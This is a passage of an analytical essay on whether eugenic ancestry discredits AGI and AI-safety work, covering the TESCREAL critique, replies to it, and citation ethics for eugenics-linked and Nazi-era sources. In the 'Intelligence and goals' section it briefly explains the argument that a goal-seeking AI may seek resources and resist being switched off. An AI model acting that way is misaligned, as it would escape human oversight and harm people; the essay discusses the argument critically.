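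Disabled people and their advocates have long objected that selecting against a condition implies that people who have it should not exist. A reply in the comments at Astral Codex Ten compares selection to telling a parent not to cut off a child's arm, which nobody takes as an insult to people with one arm. The comparison works for treatments, which leave the same child better off, but less well for selection, which replaces one possible child with another, so nobody avoids a disability they would otherwise have had. Selection can still be defensible, but its defenders need to say why one life is preferable to another, which is the judgement critics dislike.

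The discussion under GeneSmith's post shows how easily that judgement turns into contempt. One commenter calls people with an IQ of 60 "defective", but says that killing or forcibly sterilising them would be immoral. Another objects that many people with mental disabilities live independently. GeneSmith is not responsible for his readers' remarks, but a movement that measures its success in IQ points will attract people who judge human worth by IQ.

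In *A not so new eugenics*, Sparrow makes a more philosophical objection to Savulescu and others. He argues that if parents ought to produce the best consequences, the case for enhancement follows easily, but so do conclusions that its defenders would rather avoid. The duty would extend beyond preventing disease, and it would be hard to explain why society should respect parents who chose a less promising embryo. Defenders can avoid these conclusions by treating selection as permitted rather than required. The argument from existential risk makes that harder, because it is difficult to call a choice optional if it might help to save everyone.

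Laws on polygenic embryo selection vary widely. Live Science (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and France ban it, although loopholes remain, and calls for stronger regulation in the United States. de Souza (2023) considers regulation in Australia, weighing parents' reproductive liberty against the welfare of the future child and asking whether any other reason is strong enough to restrict that liberty. The New Atlantis is more hostile to embryo selection and treats the language of parental choice as an updated form of eugenics.

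Torres (2025) makes the sharpest attack on the AI argument in particular in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Torres accuses the two of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind concern for AI safety. This charge of concealment would not fit the Berkeley Genomics Project, which put "make lots of geniuses" in the title of its fundraising appeal.

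## Does a eugenic ancestry discredit work on AGI and its risks?

Torres's attack on Yudkowsky and Soares is part of a broader argument about the effort to build AGI, including the effort to make it safe. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Torres trace that effort to Anglo-American eugenics and urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead. Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna works.

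"TESCREAL" stands for seven movements. Transhumanists want people to overcome their biological limits through technology. The Extropians, who organised in 1988, were a libertarian branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself and soon far surpass humans. Modern cosmists hope that minds of many kinds will spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong, try to train themselves to reason better. The last two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

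Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from eugenics, that its discriminatory attitudes persist in them, that they drive the effort to build AGI, and that researchers should therefore give up that goal. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, adds that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups, while talk of "safety" helps their makers evade accountability. Gebru told Torres in Truthdig that she had been surprised to find "a direct link to eugenics".

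### The line from Huxley

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* goes through the paper's evidence one movement at a time. The table shows the main link to eugenics that the guide reports for each.

| Movement | Reported link | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 | A person |
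| Extropianism | Messages from 1996 in which leading members ranked races by intelligence | Quotations |
| Singularitarianism | Bostrom's 2002 passage on "dysgenic" pressures | A quotation |
| Cosmism | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of creating "transhuman AGI" | A resemblance |
| Rationalism | Preoccupation with IQ, and approving references to Charles Murray | A resemblance and citations |
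| Effective altruism | A trial scheme for scoring people partly by IQ | A resemblance |
| Longtermism | Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" | A quotation, but not about heredity |

Huxley's is the only case of descent in the ordinary sense, in which a committed eugenicist passed on an idea, and it is a strong one. Huxley, a British biologist, wrote in a 1957 essay that the human species could "transcend itself", and he expected control over heredity to help. Globaia says in one place that he developed transhumanism while he was the society's president. That cannot be right, because the essay came out two years before he took office. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because Huxley had been active in the society since long before the war.

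An article published by the University of Fribourg goes further and calls transhumanism "just eugenics in a new guise". "Just" is too strong, because transhumanists want brain implants and drugs against ageing as well as embryo selection for intelligence. In *Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences*, the philosopher Robert Wilson defines eugenic thinking more carefully, as sorting people by the desirable or undesirable traits they are likely to pass on to later generations. Embryo selection for intelligence fits this definition fairly well. A brain implant or a drug against ageing doesn't, because it changes someone who already exists and leaves open who should have children.

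Gebru and Torres address this difference by distinguishing two waves of eugenics. Proponents of the first tried to change a population over many generations by influencing who had children, while those of the second hope to do it within one generation, using genetic engineering and other technologies. It is disputed whether transhumanism should be called eugenics, though Torres told Truthdig that it is "uncontroversially considered to be a version of eugenics", namely the liberal version. If the word covers every deliberate improvement of human abilities, it also covers hearing aids, and calling something eugenics no longer explains what is wrong with it.

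In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) says that the other six movements inherit the link to eugenics through transhumanism. This account fits the Extropians and singularitarians well, since they were transhumanists themselves. It fits effective altruism less well, because that movement began with a focus on global poverty. Many effective altruists later took up transhumanist ideas about the future, but giving money for malaria nets does not draw on Huxley's ideas.

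### Do the old attitudes persist?

The paper's second premise is that the attitudes behind the first wave of eugenics are "pervasive" in these communities. Gebru and Torres support it with offensive remarks by prominent members, favourable references to Murray's work and a general preoccupation with IQ. Torres makes a related claim in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, which opens with Bostrom's 1996 email. Its subtitle includes the claim that longtermism "gets its fuel, in part, from scientific racism".

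Torres described that article as a catalogue of "some of the more egregious and shocking instances". Such a catalogue can show that these attitudes exist, but not how common they are, because its compiler looked for the worst cases. Fifty racist remarks would suggest a more widespread problem in a community of 200 people than in one of 20,000. To support "pervasive", someone would have to survey members of these movements, or randomly sample their writing, and compare the results with those for other engineers or academics.

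The items also differ in strength as evidence. Some Extropians worried in 1996 that the press might brand them "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi", which shows that they knew how their discussions looked but not that they agreed with the racist messages. Borrowing a claim about heredity from Murray counts for more than citing him on marriage rates. Torres also mentions Peter Singer, whose ideas helped inspire effective altruism, and says that in a 1980s book he "basically endorsed" infanticide for some disabled babies. Singer's influence makes this more relevant than a student's old email. But his argument concerns suffering and the interests of families, so it is evidence about attitudes to disability rather than about breeding.

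David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has collected more recent evidence in a series on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*. The series is about "human biodiversity", a label that many believers in innate racial differences in intelligence use for their views. He documents the presence of such people at events and on websites popular with rationalists and effective altruists, including Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley. This is better evidence than remarks from the 1990s, because organisers choose their speakers and a known record of such advocacy evidently did not rule someone out. However, it is evidence of what the organisers tolerated rather than what most guests believed, and other effective altruists publicly criticised the invitations.

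The evidence supports a weaker premise than the paper's. Some influential people in these movements have expressed racist or eugenic views, and parts of the movements have tolerated such views more readily than most universities or companies would. Nobody has shown that most members share them.

### Who builds AGI, and why

Gebru and Torres support the third premise with evidence about people and funding. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on AGI in 2007. Shane Legg, who developed the intelligence formula with Hutter, had suggested the term, and he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with early funding from Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Contributors to the 2007 book remarked that general intelligence had become an unpopular subject, partly because of the controversies over *The Bell Curve*. They therefore knew about the dispute over IQ and still pursued general intelligence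 in machines.

Thiel had already given more than 1.6 million dollars to Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI. In 2015 he, Musk, Sam Altman and others pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruism, later added 30 million. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it raised 704 million dollars within a year, about 71 per cent of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Without believers in transformative AI, some of these laboratories might have started much later or not at all.

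Globaia lists one payment, 5.16 million dollars from Open Philanthropy, under Musk's company xAI. The money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI, so the payment is a weaker link to xAI than a direct grant would be.

Profit explains a good deal of what is happening in AI, although Torres writes in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that little of it "makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", which would interest investors who knew nothing about transhumanism. Microsoft's reported investment of 10 billion dollars in OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant.

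Another reason for caution comes from Gebru herself, who told Truthdig that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the main developers of the deep learning methods behind current AI, were not originally part of the bundle. She said researchers like them "merged" with companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. The movements therefore supplied early money and a goal, but the methods came largely from elsewhere.

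The paper's financial evidence also shows only that these movements had influence, not that eugenics did. Bankman-Fried could have funded Anthropic because he feared an AI catastrophe, and that fear has no obvious connection with heredity. To connect Huxley to a laboratory's funding, one has to show that a specifically eugenic idea, such as a belief about which people are superior, survived each step between them.

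### The case for well-defined tasks

Gebru and Torres's recommendation is also supported by an argument that does not depend on AGI's eugenic ancestry. Engineers test a system against a description of what it should do and the conditions in which it should do it. According to an abstract on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety." Someone who translates medical leaflets into Amharic, for example, can list the likely errors and check for them, but no such list exists for a system that is supposed to do any task.

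The paper's example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days because users had made it produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, some of it antisemitic. Another example is LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images for training image generators. It was so large that nobody had checked its contents, and a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.

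This engineering argument does not depend on any link to Galton's eugenics. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also oppose AGI as the main goal of AI research, and they cite Gebru and Torres as one voice among several in a dispute about values and scientific standards. A reader can therefore accept the recommendation while rejecting the whole eugenic genealogy, which would not be enough to support the recommendation without the engineering argument.

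Narrow systems also do harm, which weakens the argument. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), a doctoral thesis by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, audits ImageNet and Tiny Images, two large collections that researchers used to train programs to recognise what is in a picture. That task is fairly well defined, yet she found offensive labels and images, and the audit led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps officials in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate, is another example. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) describes it as part of a system that separates families on the basis of records that leave out private mental health care. The tool does one well-defined job, yet a score that officials use to decide whether parents may keep their children is closer to the history of eugenics than a general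 chatbot is.

Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI earned as little as $1.32 an hour. This is a serious complaint against the company, but it is weak evidence of eugenic attitudes, because companies that filter social media have hired similar workers on similar terms without any ambition to build AGI.

### "Race science all the way down"

Bender and Hanna's charge that discussions of intelligence are "race science all the way down" is broader than Gebru and Torres's because it also applies to people outside the seven movements. Bender repeats a version of it in her encyclopedia article, where she calls human intelligence "an ill-defined concept, based on race science" and on the idea that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. Her only source there is Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*. She also endorses the TESCREAL paper's account of AGI. Valerie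 Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) makes a similar connection between AI and eugenics.

The philosopher Stephen Cave offers the best support for the general charge. He argues in a 2020 paper, "The Problem with Intelligence", that people have long used the concept of intelligence to justify domination, and he examines its part in patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism. He thinks this history still affects debates about AI. For instance, people who are used to the idea that the cleverest should rule will readily fear that a cleverer machine would rule them.

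Cave's history also counts against the wording of the charge. More than two thousand years before Galton, Aristotle defended slavery by saying that some people lacked the power to deliberate and needed masters who had it. Race science was therefore one use of an older habit of ranking people by their ability to reason, and it can't be the basis of the whole concept of intelligence. Many other uses of the concept have nothing to do with rank. A biologist who tests whether crows can plan ahead is studying intelligence without making any claim about human races.

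Bender's remark about a single number is harder to answer. Gould mainly attacked the belief that intelligence is one thing inside the head, that a test can measure it, and that the results can be used to rank people. Test designers with eugenic aims did much to spread that belief. Wilson's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists measures of intelligence, along with classifications of disability and mental illness, among the technologies that eugenicists used to find their targets. This supports criticism of one way of measuring people, which is narrower than criticism of every discussion of intelligence.

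Birhane is concerned with what researchers have forgotten. Her thesis has a section on the "collective amnesia of the dark past" in a chapter about models that are wrong and sometimes dangerous, which also considers work on detecting emotions and crime. Bender gives an example of where this forgetting leads, in systems said to identify criminals from photographs of their faces. Galton tried something similar in the 1870s, when he superimposed photographs of convicts to find a criminal type. This history is useful because a researcher who knew it would at least ask whether the new system detects criminals or merely differences in how police and passport offices take photographs.

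### Replies from the movements' defenders

Ozy Brennan makes some of the most detailed criticism of the acronym in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in Asterisk magazine, but grants that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both assume that AI will shape the whole future and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant watching Republicans argue with Democrats would likewise notice that both believe in elections and free speech.

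Brennan objects that Torres infers a single creed from these shared assumptions. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Brennan also thinks that Torres treats thought experiments as plans. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Philosophers invent such cases to test principles, and nobody will ever face that choice.

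According to Brennan, the real disagreement is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Someone who cared only about the far future and thought AI harmless would have to treat that as an emergency, and Brennan suggests that such a person might consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. If so, refuting them requires showing that it is less likely, and facts about Huxley are not evidence either way.

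This reply is a good answer to the third premise and the conclusion, but it barely addresses the first two premises, because Brennan mostly discusses Torres's other writings and doesn't take up the eugenic lineage or the racist remarks. Brennan also spends several paragraphs on Torres's opposition to economic growth, but the TESCREAL paper could be right even if that opposition is entirely mistaken.

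James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the political left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argue that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore, and that wholesale condemnation discourages people from thinking about new technologies when they need to. They were still arguing this in July 2025, when they discussed the acronym on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*.

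They are right that a movement's politics can vary. Huxley co-wrote a 1935 book that attacked Nazi racial theory. But a movement with a progressive wing can still have eugenic origins. Many early eugenicists were socialists or liberals, and Huxley ran a eugenics society despite opposing the Nazis. "Conspiracy" is also an unfair description of Gebru and Torres's argument, because the friendships, grants and conferences they list are mostly public, and they say many people working on AGI don't know about the ideologies behind it.

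### When an origin counts as evidence

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, uses the critics' own method against them by tracing their complaint that the movements resemble a religion to arguments among theologians in the early and middle twentieth century. Even if this is correct, it would not settle whether the movements resemble a religion, because a theologian can notice a real resemblance.

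Concluding that a eugenic ancestry discredits this work would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Dreams are a bad source of chemistry, but later chemists confirmed the ring by experiment, so where he got the idea is no longer a reason to doubt it.

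It had mattered until then, though, and this is why the fallacy is easy to allege too often. What someone reports is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to report it had the claim been false. The rule for changing one's mind is as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, then learns that a researcher has announced it. The invented figures below show how much the announcement should change the reader's mind.

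| Researcher | Chance of announcing it if true | Chance of announcing it if false | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Inclined to believe it | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Would announce it regardless | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A reader who discovers that a supposedly careful researcher would have announced the claim regardless should lower their estimate from 90 per cent back to 50. The discovery removes support for the claim, but it can't show that the claim is false because it doesn't lower the estimate below its starting point. If a careful and independent researcher then confirms the claim, the estimate returns to 90 per cent, whatever the first researcher's motives were.

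Eugenic origins can undermine a finding when they have shaped the measurements, as some worry they did in Lynn's selection of African samples. Fisher had a eugenic motive for predicting genetic decline, but the Icelandic result does not depend on his honesty.

Eugenic ties also matter when readers accept a claim on trust. Most readers of the 1994 statement cannot check its conclusions and rely on the signatures instead, so it is relevant that many of the signatories received grants from the Pioneer Fund. By contrast, nobody has to trust Pearson to use his correlation coefficient, because anyone can work through the algebra.

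Value judgements need separate treatment, because they are not true or false in the way that measurements are. If an early tester and a modern writer both hold that clever people matter more, the modern view is wrong for the same reasons the early one was, not because of its history. The history shows what people did when they acted on such a view, and it is a reason to check whether modern work still relies on that view under another name. The check has to look at the modern work itself, since a modern writer can use an early tester's vocabulary without agreeing with the judgement.

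### Intelligence and goals

Many arguments about AI risk rest on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in a 2012 paper. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A machine would therefore not become kind merely by becoming more capable.

In the usual argument, a system that pursues a goal effectively will then tend to seek whatever helps with most goals, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. If its goal differs from what people want, and it is effective enough at pursuing it, it may secure these things in ways that harm them. This argument can be made without the term "intelligence". It needs only effective goal-seeking, the ability to find and carry out actions that bring about a given result, which is also roughly what Legg and Hutter tried to measure.

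A chess program illustrates the separation between ability and goals. It searches possible moves and prefers those that lead to high-scoring positions. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will search just as thoroughly for ways to lose. Its ability stays the same, and we can describe that ability without a general factor, an average or a theory of heredity.

The thesis also contradicts the early eugenicists' belief that intelligence and good conduct went together. Wilson explains that their studies of "degenerate" families assumed that low intelligence was a root cause of crime and poverty, and Terman promised less crime if fewer feeble-minded people were born. Someone who expects a brilliant machine to be at least as dangerous as a stupid one has rejected that belief.

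Critics have other grounds for doubting the argument. Many would deny that a language model has goals, or would say that it has them only in the sense that a thermostat does. That is a reasonable objection about how the systems work, and defenders of the argument have to answer it with evidence about the systems' behaviour.

The assumption that ability brings power deserves more suspicion, and Cave's history helps show why. Men who ranked themselves highest in intelligence also tended to credit it with their success, though they owed much of that success to armies, inheritance and law. Jaiswal remarks in her summary that hunger and climate change don't persist simply for lack of intelligence, since solving them takes cooperation on a huge scale. If she is right, AGI will disappoint those who expect it to bring utopia, but it should also be less able to conquer the world than some people fear.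 Researchers don't need to settle what intelligence is to investigate how far a machine could get by persuading people, paying them or breaking into computers.

### People and machines on one scale

Comparing two language models on the same set of problems does not rank people. Comparing a model with people, as the AGI Score does when it requires a result in the top tenth, depends on a distribution of human scores, but those scores serve only as a reference point and do not suggest that people with low scores are worth less. The imagery around AGI is more troubling. To explain the idea of an intelligence explosion, Torres describes an AI as far above humans as humans are above cockroaches. Such comparisons rank all minds on a single scale and hint that the higher ones may treat the lower ones as they like.

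Bender thinks that the TESCREAL movements do rank people in this way. She writes that they order people by innate intelligence and disregard the value of those with a low rank. As a description of longtermism this is wrong. The standard longtermist calculation multiplies the number of future people by a change in the chance that they will exist. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, so lowering the risk of extinction by only one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average:

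10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸

That is more than a hundred million times Earth's present population. Many people find it monstrous that such a sum could outweigh the 1.3 billion people who live in poverty now, and Torres left longtermism partly because of where such reasoning might lead. But everyone in the sum counts equally, whatever their IQ. The objection is to counting merely possible people at all, or to trusting such tiny probabilities, and it is equally strong whether or not eugenics is involved.

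The scoring scheme in effective altruism is a better example for Bender's argument. Gebru and Torres take it from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a measure called "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. According to Globaia, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested it to score people. By Cremer's account, candidates could earn points for intelligence only if their IQ was above 120, and someone with an IQ of 100 lost points. About 91 per cent of the population would fall below 120. Work on AI scored highest, and work on poverty or climate change scored low.

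PELTIV was not eugenics, since employers rank applicants all the time and a scheme for deciding whom to recruit has no bearing on who should have children. It did, however, treat IQ as a measure of how much a person could matter to the future of the world, and gave an average person a negative mark. Terman would have recognised that judgement, but it is evident from the scheme's own rules and would be objectionable even if its designers had never heard of him or Galton.

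## What researchers owe when they use such sources

A claim's eugenic origin does not make it false, but an author who borrows the claim can still mislead readers about how far to trust it. How much the author needs to tell them depends on what the citation is for.

### What a citation does

Authors cite for at least four reasons, and the 1994 statement could serve for any of them.

| Purpose | Example | What the author owes readers |
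|---|---|---|
| Credit an idea | "This list of abilities comes from Gottfredson" | The right name, and an honest account of how much came from her |
| Support a factual claim | "IQ is strongly related to success in education" | A check of the data and later criticism, and a better source if one exists |
| Lend authority | "Fifty-two experts agree on this definition" | Who chose the experts, who refused to sign and who funded them |
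| Record history | "In 1994, 52 professors answered the press coverage of *The Bell Curve*" | Accurate dates and names, and rival accounts where they differ |

These references look the same in a bibliography, but an author can tell them apart by imagining the sentence without the reference. A reference gives credit if leaving it out would pass off someone else's words as the author's own. It supports a fact if readers would otherwise ask how the author knows. It lends authority if leaving it out would only make the sentence sound less impressive.

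Researchers should read any source they cite, whatever their purpose. The American Society of Human Genetics gives an example of the risk in *Facing Our History* (2023), a report on its own past. In 1965 the geneticist Patricia Jacobs published "Aggressive behaviour, mental subnormality and the XYY male", a study of men in institutions who had an extra Y chromosome. These men were less violent than the other inmates, but the title suggested the opposite, so anyone who cited the paper from its title alone misreported its findings. People used the paper to argue that crime has a genetic basis, and in 1982 Jacobs said that she should not have worded the title that way.

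An article is short enough to read in full. For a long book such as Fisher's from 1930, the relevant chapters and a good review are usually enough. Gottfredson has useful advice on this in Wainer and Robinson's *Interview of Linda S. Gottfredson*, where she recalls that finding patterns in other people's studies meant "looking past the authors' own conclusions".

Aguilera Briones poses five questions about definitions of AGI: who wrote the definition, what they stood to gain, who certifies that something meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it. Some of these questions also help in assessing a reference cited for its authority, such as the 1994 statement. Gottfredson wrote it, many signatories had received Pioneer Fund grants, and nobody has the job of revising it. Aguilera Briones points out that an author's stake in a definition makes it less suitable as a public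 standard, though it does not make the definition wrong.

### Choosing a definition of intelligence

Suppose an AI researcher has tested how well a language model plans delivery routes. She wants to open her paper with a definition of intelligence and finds one that mentions planning in point 1 of the 1994 statement. She has four options.

| Course | Credit | Accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite the statement without comment | Correct | Readers may mistake a disputed view for a settled one | Falls if a reader opens the article |
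| Cite it with context | Correct | Good, if she gets the context right | High, at the price of a digression |
| Cite another definition | Correct only if she really used it | Depends on how well it fits her test | Fairly high, but the new source may have problems too |
| State her own | She must still name anything she borrowed | Best, because she can define what she tested | Readers may suspect that she chose a test her model would pass |

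Citing such a source without comment takes the least effort, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether the citing author accepts its claims about race or never saw them. When Bender followed the reference in the "Sparks" paper, she found a list of average IQs for racial groups.

To add context, she could write: "Our description of intelligence comes from a 1994 statement that Linda Gottfredson drafted and 52 professors signed. It also contains disputed claims about race, which we do not use, and some signatories advocated eugenics." The note would have to be accurate, and calling the description "a eugenic definition", for example, would be a mistake. Even an accurate note would be out of place at the start of a paper about delivery routes.

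If she prefers another source, she could use Legg and Hutter's definition, which suits a route planner better because it is about achieving goals. The description in the American Psychological Association's 1996 report would also work. Both sources are connected to the statement, since Legg and Hutter cite it and three members of the association's task force signed it. She may never find a source without awkward connections, so she should choose one that fits her experiment and whose evidence is sound. Keeping Gottfredson's words and attributing them to someone else would be worse than citing Gottfredson without comment.

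She could write her own definition, such as that a model plans well if its route is no more than 5 per cent longer than the shortest one. Readers can check this without a theory of intelligence, though they will find it harder to compare her results with those in other papers. She should also explain why she values short routes over, for example, regular breaks for the drivers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize researchers who present such choices as purely technical, and give Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence" as an example. They decline to define AGI and list other people's definitions in an appendix. That works in a paper about the dispute, but an experimenter has to decide what to measure.

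Her own definition is the best choice for this paper, and she could leave out the word "intelligence" altogether. A historian of AI, or anyone comparing definitions, would need to cite the statement with context.

### Deleted references and hidden debts

An author who regrets a citation may delete it, as Bubeck's team did, according to Bender and Hanna. If the borrowed words stay in the paper, deleting the citation hides their source from critics. If the author removes the words too, the paper no longer relies on the source, but people who read or cited the earlier version never learn what was wrong with it.

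The Nuremberg Code is a set of ten principles for experiments on people, which judges included in their 1947 verdict on Nazi doctors. In *The Nuremberg Code*, Ghooi (2011) argues that six of the ten derive from guidelines in force in Germany since 1931, which the judges did not mention, and he calls this plagiarism. That seems harsh, since judges do not write for academic credit, but the omission does mislead. Readers who think the principles were new in 1947 may suppose that the doctors had no such rules to follow.

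In a good correction notice, the authors identify the passage, explain the change and state whether any result depends on it. The researcher with the delivery routes might write:

> Version 2 has a new definition of planning. In version 1 we quoted "Mainstream Science on Intelligence" (1994) without mentioning its disputed claims about race or some signatories' advocacy of eugenics. A reader pointed this out. No experiment or result has changed.

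The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, advises editors who retract an article to state who is retracting it and why, link the notice to the article, and make the notice free to read. The article normally stays available, clearly labelled as retracted. *Psychological Science* gave the authors' reasons in its notice when it retracted their paper on national IQs. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors makes authors responsible for checking that they do not cite retracted articles, except to discuss the retraction. Unreliable findings and unethical research are grounds for retraction, but citing a eugenics-linked source is not, so a short correction is more appropriate in that case.

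### Nazi experiments and the Pernkopf atlas

Doctors have long argued about whether to use research far more cruel than a mental test. Pozos's *Nazi Hypothermia Research* describes how doctors at the Dachau concentration camp kept prisoners in tanks of ice water until they lost consciousness, after 70 to 90 minutes, and then tried to rewarm them. The German air force wanted to learn how to save pilots who came down in the North Sea.

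Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, set out the arguments for and against using such data. Supporters say that nobody can undo the harm and that the results might save lives. Opponents reply that scientists who build on such work become complicit in it, particularly if they don't condemn it, and use the victims a second time without their consent. Farahani and Janhonen would allow some uses, such as research on life-threatening conditions, if a board that included the victims' representatives approved. Anyone citing the data would mark each reference as unethical research and leave out the original researchers' names. Marking the references is a good idea. Leaving out the names denies the researchers any honour, but it also makes it harder for readers to find criticism of their work.

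All this assumes the data are worth using. Leo Alexander, an American army doctor, analysed the Dachau records just after the war. He wrote that the final report met "all the criteria of objective and accurate observation", but later concluded that the results were undependable, according to NOVA. Berger reviewed the experiments in *Nazi Science* (1990) and found critical shortcomings in their content and credibility. He wrote in *Ethics in scientific communication* (1994) that scientists had maintained for almost 50 years that the study was valuable. An author who cited only Alexander's first report would have repeated a judgement that Alexander later abandoned.

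A better source also existed for the main practical finding. Pozos explains that a German radiologist, Georg August Weltz, had already found that rapid rewarming prevented many deaths in guinea pigs, and that a Russian scientist had reported the same in animals in 1894. Animal studies are imperfect evidence about people, but a doctor could credit the idea of rapid rewarming to them without citing the Dachau experiments.

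Pozos, himself a hypothermia researcher, at first defended using the data. Farahani and Janhonen report that by 1992 he had concluded that scientists should have access to the data but should not cite them. A scientist who used the data and followed this advice would conceal the work's reliance on them. Pozos avoided this problem by choosing not to use the data in his own work.

The US Environmental Protection Agency faced a similar choice over phosgene, a poisonous gas that some factories use. Washington City Paper reports that one of the agency's drafts cited a 1943 experiment in which Nazi doctors exposed 52 prisoners to the gas. Twenty-two of the agency's scientists objected, and the citation disappeared from the draft. Such a deletion is honest only if the agency's conclusions no longer depend on the experiment's data.

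Even criticism of the experiments can cause offence. The letter *Nazi science* (1991) complains that the *New England Journal of Medicine* opposed publishing the data and then printed them in Berger's article. The objection to repeating the results has some merit, but without the article, doctors might have gone on believing that the experiments were sound. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a code for medical research on people, editors should reject reports of experiments that broke its rules. *The publication of ethically uncertain research* notes that some journals have instead published ethically suspect studies with an editorial discussing the problem.

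The arguments about consent apply to only some eugenics-linked sources. They could apply to test results from people held in state institutions, as Carrie Buck was in Virginia, but they do not apply to a definition that professors approved by fax, because nobody suffered in producing it.

The pictures in Eduard Pernkopf's anatomy atlas are good, and the question is how to present them. Pernkopf was a committed Nazi who ran the anatomy institute at the University of Vienna. From 1939 a decree sent the bodies of executed prisoners to anatomy departments, and his artists may have drawn some of them. Some artists worked swastikas into their signatures. In *Body of evidence*, Mages and Lohr (2017) recount that two writers called for an investigation in 1996. The following year the university sent libraries a one-page sheet about Pernkopf and his possible use of victims, and left them to decide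 "whether and in what way" to use the atlas.

Mages and Lohr, librarians in Buffalo, New York, taught a seminar on the atlas to ten medical students and then asked them what the library should do with its copies. Eight wanted to make them available with historical information, two wanted to promote them with that information, and none wanted to withdraw them. The students were volunteers who had just heard the librarians explain the atlas's teaching value, so they are not a fair sample of doctors. The sheet is a better precedent than the vote. It is a page long, and a library can keep it inside the book, where readers will see it before they use the pictures.

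### Inquiries and apologies

Several institutions have examined their own part in eugenics. University College London (UCL) commissioned an inquiry into its history of eugenics in 2018, after a scandal over conferences on its premises. According to Prospect, a student newspaper said one conference had "hosted white supremacist academics", and UCL replied that outsiders had booked the events without telling its officials the details. In 2020 the inquiry recommended an apology and new names for rooms and prizes, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL to begin process of renaming buildings named after eugenicists*.

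UCL acted on both points. It renamed two lecture theatres and a building named after Galton and Pearson, The Independent reported, and later removed Fisher's name from a research centre. Its president apologised in January 2021 and said the university's involvement in eugenics was contrary to its "founding values of equality, openness and humanity", according to The Boar (2021).

UCL's Department of Statistical Science, which Pearson founded, still teaches methods that he and Galton developed, as its *UCL Eugenics Inquiry* (2021) acknowledges. But its Galton Lecture Theatre is now called room 115. A notice outside explains the change, and new students hear a short talk about the department's history. Tom Fearn, a professor there, says the practical lesson for statisticians is that it is "really easy to see things in data that you want to see".

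Nine of the inquiry's 16 members refused to sign its final report, partly because it stopped at the 1930s and did not investigate the recent conferences. Their objection was reasonable, because the recent past is more awkward for an institution and more useful to its readers. An AI researcher who mentioned Galton but left out the Pioneer Fund would repeat the report's mistake.

In October 2021 the American Psychological Association apologised for its part in racism. It said that psychologists had promoted eugenics and used intelligence tests that were "normed on White samples, culturally-biased", according to a news story that IBW21 republished. Readers should not treat the apology as new evidence about bias in tests, because it expresses the association's regret and a claim about bias needs data. The association's own task force had examined test bias in 1996.

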